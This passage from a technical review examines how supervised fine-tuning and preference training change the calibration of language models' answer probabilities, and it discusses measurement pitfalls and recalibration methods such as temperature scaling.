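### A temperature taken from the base model

Since the base model's answer probabilities are usually the better calibrated ones, He and colleagues use them as the target for a correction. They choose the temperature $T$ that brings the chat model's distribution over the options closest to the base model's:

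$$\min_T\ \sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{chat},T}(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

Five questions per task are enough to fit the temperature by comparing two distributions, but this method requires access to a well-calibrated base model. Ordinary temperature scaling is less reliable with so few questions because it fits the temperature to right and wrong answers, and five questions can easily misrepresent a model's accuracy.

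Averaging the results for Llama-2-Chat 70B over MMLU's 57 subjects gives an ECE of 0.174 without correction, 0.150 with a temperature fitted to five answers, and 0.096 with the temperature fitted to the base model. The constant temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used gives 0.112, so most of the improvement does not require the base model. Fitting the temperature to the base model raised the ECE in eight subjects.

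The fitted temperatures show that post-training sharpened this model much more on some tasks than others. They were 1.25 for a set of science questions, 1.33 for judging film reviews, 2.27 for MMLU, 3.05 for TruthfulQA and 3.62 for detecting toxic comments. The film and toxicity tasks both have two options, so the effect is easy to calculate if the sharpening was uniform within each task. A base probability of 0.70 on a toxic comment becomes 0.96, while 0.90 on a film review becomes 0.95. The order of answers within each task would stay the same, but anyone who applied a single MSP threshold to both tasks would wrongly trust this toxicity answer more than the film answer.

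### How supervised fine-tuning raises confidence

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration from pre-training onwards in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. For pre-training, they used Pythia, eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with many saved checkpoints. When the models predicted the next word of ordinary text, ECE fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising. This fits the local-optimality theory, in which calibration is one of the improvements that are easy to make during training.

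The Pythia models scored barely above chance on MMLU, but the larger ones had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) because their confidence was lower. Low confidence also explains Falcon 7B's low ECE.

In a post-training experiment, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on example replies. Calibration got worse, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Calibration worsened more with replies written by another language model than with human ones. It worsened less with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. Evidently, a model keeps more of its calibration when fine-tuning changes it less.

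In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on two sets of example replies, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture, without any preference training. They tested the models on translated exam questions from GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question and covers 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options and covers 29 languages.

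Their confidence score is close to a renormalised MSP. They computed the perplexity of each option, a measure of how unlikely the model finds it, and normalised the results into probabilities. Each pair of values in the table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for OpenHermes first, then Tulu 3.

| Model | Questions | Base | After SFT | After SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
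| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 / 0.100 | 0.087 / 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 / 0.185 | 0.044 / 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.107 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 / 0.066 | 0.043 / 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 / 0.163 | 0.153 / 0.148 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 / 0.073 | 0.032 / 0.038 |

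SFT alone raised ECE in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where the base model was already poorly calibrated. The increases varied greatly. On GlobalMMLU, fine-tuning on the same OpenHermes data raised ECE by 0.27 in Gemma 2 and by 0.01 in Mistral.

Fine-tuning also worsened calibration in languages that the tuning data did not contain. In Yoruba, the tuned model's confidence rose while its accuracy stayed the same, because fine-tuning had made the model more confident in general.

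Label smoothing reduces the problem by changing the training target. Ordinary SFT assigns a target of 1 to the token in the example reply and 0 to every other token. With a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ possible tokens, the target becomes

$$\tilde q_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,q_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 and a large vocabulary, the loss is lowest when the model gives a completely predictable token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. ECE was lower with smoothing in all twelve comparisons, and Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

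Label smoothing counters overconfidence by adding a bias toward underconfidence. A model at the optimum of the smoothed loss would be underconfident on its own training examples, giving 0.9 to tokens that are always right and 0.45 to tokens that are right half the time. Smoothing preserves the order of these probabilities, so at the optimum it should leave AUROC unchanged.

### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

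In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) identify a feature of the training examples that worsens the overconfidence. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, into those that Llama 3 8B already answered correctly in repeated attempts and those it did not. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that mixed the two groups in different proportions.

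Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. When all the questions were known, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps but confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when all the questions were unknown.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the speed of learning, since a model quickly fits what it already knows. Selection also has an effect, because the known questions were chosen as ones that the model gets right. A probability near 1 is therefore appropriate for them, but the test questions include many that the model gets wrong. The word task that He and colleagues used led to the same mismatch by the end of training.

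This study also measured AUROC, which after 600 steps was 77% in the model trained on known questions and 85% in the model trained on unknown ones. In the first model, right and wrong answers both had an average confidence above 85%. The training that harmed calibration thus also left the MSP a worse filter, which an order-preserving rescaling of confidence could not do. The models had already undergone instruction tuning, so the comparison concerns a further round of SFT on exam questions, not the step from base model to assistant.

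Removing a quarter of the questions the model already knew from the fine-tuning data improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, instead uses low log loss during training to estimate which examples the model already knows. It adds a penalty on high confidence, such as label smoothing, for those examples and trains on the others as usual. CogCalib lowered the average ECE of Llama 3 8B by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

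### SFT or preference training

These experiments show that SFT can do damage, but not that it causes most of the damage. He et al. measured confidence on MMLU at each stage of two public training pipelines. In AlpacaFarm, which takes the 7-billion-parameter Llama through SFT and then PPO, confidence rose at both stages. In Zephyr, which takes Mistral 7B through SFT and then DPO, confidence stayed level during SFT and rose sharply with DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

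Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in sampled written answers, where the SFT version of Mistral was better calibrated than the DPO version.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured token entropy in the Zephyr checkpoints. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability at one token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log P(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Liu averaged it over the tokens of written answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions. The average was 1.18 in the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the fall. This agrees with the result of He and colleagues but is not an independent replication, because both studies used the same three checkpoints.

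Liu also sampled ten answers to each of the 200 questions and grouped similar answers. All ten fell into one group for no questions in the base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the loss of variety, but these counts are small.

The average number of groups, calculated over all 200 questions, shows a different pattern. In Zephyr, it fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages lowered it by almost the same amount. In a second pipeline, Tulu 3, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.

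In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used a task in which the prompt gives the correct probabilities. For example, they asked a model 200 times to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. They measured error as the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. A model that always answered A would have an error of 0.3.

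In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the average error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased the error by about the same amount. The error also rose in Mistral 7B v0.3, from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the chat-tuned one, although its public description mentions SFT and no RLHF.

Jang and colleagues then varied the amount of SFT directly. They scaled the difference between the weights of the OLMo 2 base and SFT models by a factor and added it to the base model. Larger factors increased both the error and the probability of the most likely answer, which rose from 0.40 to 0.55. Extra training without instructions did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which trained on a great deal of such text, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned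 version. Because the task has no right or wrong answers, these results show that post-training concentrates probability, but not how it affects correctness prediction.

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite view of preference training, listing RLHF as a stage that helps maintain calibration. The results are compatible if SFT had already harmed calibration in their model and RLHF added little further harm. In Zephyr, SFT had not changed confidence, so the whole rise occurred during DPO.

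The evidence does not support blaming preference training alone. SFT without preference training raised confidence or ECE in LLaMA, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and the main case of harmless SFT comes from a single Mistral pipeline. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that preference training usually raises confidence further. The word-task experiment is the fairest test of the two methods because both started from the same base model. In that experiment, DPO on letters caused more overconfidence than SFT on letters.

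Variety in written answers may be a poor substitute for measuring calibration. Liu found that Tulu 3 kept almost all of its variety, but *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports notably poor calibration in a Tulu model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the two papers used similar versions of Tulu, a model can lose calibration without losing variety in its answers. The second paper found the official Llama 3.1 8B decently calibrated but says it is unclear which stage of training that model represents, so comparing it with Tulu does not isolate the effect of post-training.

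### Biased rewards and preference collapse

Preference training could raise confidence because the reward is biased, or because the optimisation exaggerates even an unbiased reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) argues that reward models are biased towards confident wording, and proposes calibrating the reward to correct this.

Such a bias might lead the reward model to add a bonus of $2\beta$ to any reply that sounds certain. Under the KL formula, the probability of "It is definitely B" relative to "It may be B" would then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, whether or not B is right. But the replies "A", "B", "C" and "D" all sound equally certain, so each gains the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised and leaves the MSP unchanged. A preference for confident wording can therefore explain why chat models express too much certainty in words,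 but it can explain an inflated MSP only if the effect of the training also spreads from the wording to the choice of letter.

Preference collapse does not require a biased reward. According to Liu, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2024 that RLHF with a KL penalty can cause it even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the SFT model gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the perfect reward for A exceeds that for B by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The log-odds of A after training are then

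$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

With $\beta=1$, A ends up with a probability of 0.70, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Liu gives for both Zephyr and Tulu 3, A ends up with 0.9998, so the model almost never produces the answer that 30% of people prefer.

Even $\beta=1$ does not guarantee a match. If the SFT model already gave A a probability of 0.70, training on the reward would apply the same preference again and raise that probability to 0.84.

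The argument also applies to exam answers if the reward follows the same pattern, with 70% now being the chance that an answer is right. But preference data rarely consist of exam answer letters, so this cause also requires the effect to spread from one kind of reply to another. The word-task experiment shows that this can happen, since DPO on a trivial task made Llama overconfident on MMLU.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* applies the idea of preference collapse to calibration and proposes a further round of fine-tuning after RLHF or DPO. It tests this calibration-aware fine-tuning on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Tulu, Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral), comparing it with temperature scaling and with the unmodified models. Besides ECE, it measures accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's reply, because a method that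 restored calibration by undoing the preference training would be of little use. The four models were chosen for their poor calibration, so they are suitable for testing a repair but provide little evidence of how often chat models need one.

### Whether the ranking survives

Liu makes the strongest claim about ranking, which is that RLHF narrows the range of token entropy, "preserving ordinal discrimination while destroying probabilistic calibration". Liu bases this claim on answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions, where token entropy had an ECE of 0.182 and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 59.9%.

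There is no base-model result to compare with either figure, so the experiment cannot show that RLHF preserved one or destroyed the other. An AUROC of 59.9% also falls just inside the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel called a failure. Entropy did better on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 72.4%, but answer length alone reached 84.9%.

Entropy differs from the MSP in ways that affect both results. It depends on the whole distribution, not only its highest value. If a model gives A a probability of 0.90 and B the remaining 0.10, the entropy is 0.33. If B, C and D share the 0.10 equally, the entropy is 0.43, although the MSP is 0.90 in both cases. Entropy is also not a probability of being right, so it has to be converted to one before an ECE can be calculated, and a poor ECE may be due to the conversion.

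The larger difference is that Liu averaged entropy over every token of a written answer. Most of those tokens concern wording, and a model may split its probability between two phrasings of the same correct fact. It may also repeat a popular misconception fluently, which is what TruthfulQA tests for. In half of the 24 TruthfulQA categories that Liu examined, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. An answer letter involves no choice of wording, so the MSP could rank answers much better than Liu's averaged entropy does in the same model.

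The AUROCs of 77% and 85% that Wang and colleagues measured are more relevant because both come from multiple-choice answers and only the training data differed. Fine-tuning can therefore change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The direct test for preference training would be to calculate the AUROC of the MSP in Mistral 7B, its SFT version and Zephyr on the same exam questions. All three checkpoints are public, and He and colleagues have run them on MMLU, but they reported accuracy, confidence and ECE without an AUROC.

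## How the prompt and the choice of token affect the result

Answer probabilities are comparable between models only if researchers measure them at the point where each model gives its answer. A single prompt may not allow this for both a base model and a chat model. Without solved examples, a base model may continue the text with an explanation or another question instead of a letter. A chat model may open with a phrase such as "Sure". Either way, the first token's probability depends on how the reply begins as well as on which option the model favours, two influences that He and colleagues separated as format and answer uncertainty.

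### When the first token is not the answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable option letter at a chat model's first token differs from the option chosen in its written reply. They gave MMLU questions to six Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral chat models and told them to reply with a single letter. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply.

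The written answer and the first-token answer differed on 51% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35% for the 13B version and 13% for the 70B version. For the Mistral and Mixtral models, they differed on 9% to 15%. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first-token answers. It refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, where the first-token method still produced a letter and a probability.

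Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration or AUROC. But if a researcher took confidence from the first token and correctness from the written reply, the confidence would belong to a different option from the one in the reply on up to half of the questions, which would tend to push the AUROC towards 50%. Taking both from the first token avoids this mismatch, but the result then doesn't describe the written replies that users see.

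Newer chat models have the same problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. They checked again after starting the model's reply with a fixed stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table gives their MMLU results without and with the stem. The calibration error is a variant of ECE whose bins adapt to the data.

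| Model | Likeliest token is a letter (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 / 99.3 | 0.206 / 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 / 97.0 | 0.246 / 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 / 61.9 | 0.173 / 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 / 41.2 | 0.187 / 0.167 |

The stem removed more than a third of Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error, so reading the first token carelessly can make post-training look more harmful than it is. Most of the error still remained in all four models. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the answer. For example, "A possible answer could be C" begins with "A".

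The first token can also have a very high probability for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was about the same when the researchers forced it to start with other tokens. If that probability were used as a confidence score, it would have a high expected calibration error (ECE) on questions the model often gets wrong, and it would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

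### Whole vocabulary or options only

Renormalising over the answer options keeps a base model from looking underconfident just because it is unlikely to begin its answer with an option letter. But it also produces a confidence score when the model is about to write something else.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that renormalising over the permitted replies can produce a forecast even when the model gives those replies almost no probability. The paper's prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹².

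Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 49%, no better than chance. The AUROC rose to 62% when the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number came next.

A renormalised score can still be useful when the total probability is low. Guo and colleagues also tested the default P(True) score in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating the uncertainty of language models. The score uses the probability of "True" at a point where the Qwen3 models usually wrote a letter. Its AUROC was indistinguishable from chance on MMLU and below chance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Renormalising "True" against "False" at the same point raised the AUROC to 66% on MMLU and 86% on TriviaQA, although the two words typically had a combined probability below one in ten million.

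Renormalising may therefore or may not recover a useful ranking. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the total probability of the options, which can be done without knowing the correct answers, and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign. This check is often impossible with proprietary models. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer letters, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 provided no log-probabilities.

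### Finding the answer in the reply

Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first option letter followed by a period, or for a letter alone if they found none, instead of always using the first token. This search finds the answer even when the reply opens with a word such as "Sure". In their data, 87% of the replies began with a letter and a period, and 92% contained that sequence somewhere.

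When a model has written out reasoning that leads to an option, the probability of the answer letter depends on that reasoning, so the letter may be almost certain even if the reasoning is wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning raised the Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 70.1%, but also raised its ECE from 0.005 to 0.038. If only the chat model reasons before answering, comparing it with the base model would mix this effect with that of post-training.

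Plaut and colleagues also tried multiplying the top probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. The product is the probability of the whole reply, which falls as the reply gets longer. If the answer letter has a probability of 0.90 and the model adds twenty tokens of explanation at 0.95 each, the product is 0.32.

With this product as the score, the fifteen chat models were no longer consistently overconfident, because some answers became underconfident. Calibration remained poor and only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.19, p = 0.50). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, close to the 0.81 for the answer letter. Using the product changed little here because most replies were short. In a comparison with base models, it would lower the confidence of whichever version wrote more.

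### The space before the letter

For many models, "D" and " D" with a leading space are different tokens. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the researcher should read the probability of "D". Without the space, the researcher should read the probability of " D", which matches how the model's tokenizer normally splits the text.

*Mind the Gap* compared both choices on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, using probabilities renormalised over the letters. The ECE values for its four pairs of base and chat models are below, in percentage points.

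| Model | Space in the prompt, base / chat | Space with the letter, base / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 / 4.19 | 0.50 / 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.47 / 3.91 | 1.16 / 4.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 / 20.34 | 1.74 / 20.36 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.40 / 12.83 | 0.51 / 11.98 |

Putting the space in the prompt makes every base model look worse, while its effect on the chat models is small or varies in direction. It therefore tends to understate the damage from post-training. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference between base and chat is 12.9 points with the space in the prompt and 18.6 with the space in the answer token.

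The chat models' ECE values may still understate the error in the MSP. The paper's formula uses only the chosen letter, but Gemma's ECE of 20.4 is close to what scoring all four letters would produce. A chat model that always gave its choice a probability of 1 and was right 57.8% of the time would have an ECE of 42 for the chosen letter and 21 across all four.

### Replies without an answer letter

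The rule that Plaut and colleagues used for replies with no answer letter (wrong, with an MSP of zero) raises AUROC, because every such reply ranks below every right answer. If $A$ is the AUROC on the other replies, $u$ is the share of replies without a letter and $e$ is the overall error rate, the measured value is

$$A'=A+\frac{u}{e}\,(1-A)$$

If the rule applied to 0.4% of replies, as in their study, and 40% of answers were wrong, it would raise an AUROC of 65% by about a third of a percentage point.

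In a base model the effect could be large. If a fifth of its replies contained no letter and it got 60% of the rest right, an AUROC of 65% on the replies with letters would become 78% on all replies. With ten bins of equal size, two would contain only replies without a letter. Those replies have zero confidence and count as wrong, so the two bins would have no calibration error, and an ECE of 0.15 on the other replies would fall to 0.12 overall.

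When Plaut and colleagues first tested Falcon 7B, many of its replies were just a period or an end-of-text token, which made its errors very easy to detect. They fixed this by removing the final line break from the prompt, for this model only. In the published results, Falcon 7B's average AUROC is close to chance, so its errors had been easy to detect because of the format, not because of useful uncertainty about the answers.

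Leaving out replies that miss the required format could also bias the comparison. If one model tends to miss the format on hard questions, its remaining questions are easier than those used to score the other model.

### Preference for certain option letters

Models also tend to choose some letters more than others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found this in 20 models on three sets of questions. In one test they moved the right answer to the same letter on every MMLU question. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

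| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The two Falcon models are equally accurate when the answer options are in their original order, but the base model does best when the correct answer is C and the tuned model does best when it is D. A test with many correct answers at D would make instruction tuning look beneficial when it had only changed which letter the model favours.

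Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the letter tokens and less to the order of the options. They proposed a correction that treats the probability of each letter as the product of a prior for the letter and a belief about the option, renormalised:

$$P(d_i)=\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{belief}}(o_i)}{\sum_j P_{\text{prior}}(d_j)\,P_{\text{belief}}(o_j)}$$

where $d_i$ is the letter and $o_i$ is the option beside it. Suppose the priors for A to D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's belief is 0.70 in one option and 0.10 in each of the others. The MSP is then 0.82 if the favoured option is at A but 0.44 if it is at D. An option with a belief of only 0.50 gets an MSP of 0.67 at A, so it outranks the stronger belief at D. Such reversals can lower AUROC.

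Letter preferences can also raise ECE without changing any answer. If the belief of 0.70 is calibrated and the favoured option appears equally often at each letter, the ECE is 0.12. Averaging the option's probability over four orders, so that it appears once beside each letter, gives 0.66 every time and reduces the ECE to 0.04. This requires four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues need fewer runs because they estimate the letter prior from a small sample of questions and apply it to the rest.

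The prior has little effect when the belief is strong. At a belief of 0.97, the MSP in this example is 0.98 at A and 0.92 at D. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that models that process images chose letters fairly evenly on easy questions but became more biased on hard ones.

Newer models still differ in which letter they favour. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided D. These tests did not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position.

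Shuffling the options once does not remove the bias from individual questions. In *Mind the Gap*, the Llama 3.1 8B base model had nearly the same ECE on MMLU under five random option orders, from 0.004 to 0.006. Each order mixed favourable and unfavourable positions, so the ECE could stay stable even if the MSP on particular questions changed a lot.

### Option text, solved examples and numerical precision

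One way to avoid letter preferences is to remove the letters and score the text of each option. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the bias in most models but usually lowered accuracy. For the open models, they divided each option's log-likelihood by the option's length, since longer texts are less likely.

They did not calculate ECE or AUROC. Scores based on option text also depend on how common a phrase is, which could worsen both measures. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration when their base models had to write out options without letter labels.

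A zero-shot test over the whole vocabulary can overstate a base model's ECE, because the model needs solved examples to learn the format, as He and colleagues found. Solved examples help less when the prompt supplies "Answer:" and the probabilities cover only the letters. With this setup, five examples lowered the ECE of the Llama 3.1 8B base model only from 0.0050 to 0.0037 in *Mind the Gap*.

Examples did not help the chat models in the same way. When Plaut and colleagues added five examples to the prompt, AUROC fell slightly overall and calibration error, if anything, rose slightly. Accuracy still correlated with the AUROC of the MSP (0.69 in their text, 0.62 in a caption) but not with calibration error (−0.02). For the Max Logit, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.43 and was no longer significant.

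The letters in the examples can also bias the answers. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B survey questions with a single dummy example whose answer was C. The first-token method then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example but told the model to start with a letter.

The effect of numerical precision is less clear. Plaut and colleagues did not report a full-precision check of their 4-bit models. If rounding the weights raised the log-odds by 0.2, an MSP of 0.60 would rise to 0.65, but an MSP of 0.99 would rise only to 0.992. Random shifts would add noise to the ranking and tend to lower AUROC, while a systematic shift could raise or lower ECE. If researchers quantize only one model in a base-chat pair, they cannot separate the effect of quantization from that of post-training.

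### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of a base model with its chat version needs the following:

- Both models answer the same questions at the same numerical precision, with each option appearing once beside every letter.
- Both replies begin with the same stem, and the researchers read the token that naturally follows it, including any leading space.
- The results include the total probability of the option letters, and the MSP both over the whole vocabulary and after renormalising.
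- Both models get the same solved examples, with the right answers spread over the letters, and a second run without examples.
- The chat model runs with and without its chat template, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template itself can affect calibration.
- Replies without an answer letter are counted separately, and the results show what happens with and without them.
- ECE and AUROC both use the probability of the chosen letter, with the same bins for both models.

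*Mind the Gap* meets several of these conditions for calibration. It uses a large set of questions and the same stem for both versions, but its instructions differ between base and chat models, and it does not report AUROC.

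## What recalibration and abstention experiments recover

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training without changing its weights or answers, so it can help show what post-training destroyed. If a correction with one adjustable number makes a chat model's varied MSPs match its accuracy, the probabilities must already have contained information about which answers were more likely to be correct. Abstention experiments test for the same information by letting a model decline questions on which its MSP is low.

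### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described for image classifiers in 2017, divides all logits by one constant $T$. With labelled answers, the fit takes five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and keep them apart from the test questions.
2. Run the model on each question and record the logits of all the options.
3. Divide the logits by a trial value of $T$, apply the softmax, and note the probability of the right option.
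4. Average the log loss over the questions, and repeat with other values of $T$ until the loss is as low as possible.
5. Apply that $T$ to the test questions and compare the ECE before and after.

In symbols, with $z_i$ for the logits on question $i$ and $y_i$ for its right option,

$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers all MSPs, and a temperature below 1 raises them. The option with the highest logit still has the highest probability, so accuracy does not change.

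How well this works depends on how post-training changed the MSP. The calibrated base model from earlier has an MSP of 0.60 on half of its two-option questions and 0.90 on the other half. The table shows three ways post-training might change these values, and the result of the best temperature in each case.

| Change in post-training | MSPs after it | Best $T$ | Corrected MSPs | ECE before / after | AUROC |
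|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 | 0.69, 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.09 / 0 | 70% |
| Equal reward advantage of $2\beta$ | 0.92, 0.985 | 2.6 | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.09 | 70% |
| MSP always 0.97 | 0.97 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.22 / 0 | 50% |

Temperature scaling fully reverses uniform sharpening. It only halves the error from an equal reward advantage, because that advantage adds a constant to the log-odds and temperature scaling can only multiply them. The model whose MSP is always 0.97 also becomes perfectly calibrated, although its MSP is the same for right and wrong answers. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore evidence that the MSP still predicts correctness only if the corrected MSPs vary between questions. Temperature scaling doesn't change the AUROC in any of the three cases.

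Kadavath and colleagues needed only one temperature to recalibrate the RLHF model they tested, but He and colleagues needed quite different temperatures for different tasks. A single temperature may therefore not work well for everything a chat model does.

### A temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this compromise in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They added one small transformer layer that predicts a separate temperature for every token from the chat model's last hidden state. They trained the layer on general instructions and replies, without any exam questions.

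When the model's most likely token matches the token in the example reply, the training loss is the ordinary log loss, which rewards high confidence. Otherwise, the loss rewards low confidence by setting the target to an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. Xie and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss can raise confidence even when the model is wrong.

They compared the method on MMLU with a single temperature fitted to the same replies. The table gives the ECE.

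| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The comparison puts the single temperature at a disadvantage. Most tokens in a reply concern wording, so the temperature that suits them may not suit an answer letter. A temperature fitted to labelled exam questions would probably have done better. The adaptive method's results also depended heavily on the loss. With the ordinary log loss, it only reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B to 0.226.

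This method gives each question its own temperature, so it can change how questions rank by MSP and therefore raise or lower the AUROC. Xie and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. Their result shows that the hidden state helps predict how much correction an answer needs, but not that the MSP itself kept its information about correctness.

### The base model as the reference

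Labelled answers can be expensive, especially in fields where only experts can write them. He et al. did without them by fitting the chat model's temperature to its base model.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that fitting a chat model's temperature to its base model's probabilities tends to overcorrect, leaving the chat model underconfident. They traced the problem to questions on which the two models choose different options. On these questions, the base model gives the chat model's choice a low probability, and the fit raises the temperature to match it. But if the chat model changed its answer because of something it learned in post-training, that low probability is a poor guide to whether the new answer is correct.

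For example, suppose every question has two options and the chat model's MSP is always 0.84. On 80% of the questions, the base model chooses the same answer as the chat model and gives it a probability of 0.70. On the other 20%, the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability of 0.40. Fitting to all the questions produces a temperature of 2.9, which lowers the chat model's MSP to 0.64, the average of the base model's probabilities for the chat model's choices. Fitting only to the questions where the models agree produces a temperature of 2.0 and an MSP of 0.70.

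Which fit is better depends on how often the chat model is right when its answer differs from the base model's. Suppose the chat model is right on 70% of the questions where the models agree. If it is also right on 60% of the others, its accuracy is 0.68, so the fit to all questions is off by 0.04 and the fit to agreements by 0.02. If it is right on only 40% of the others, as the base model's probabilities imply, its accuracy is 0.64 and the fit to all questions is exact.

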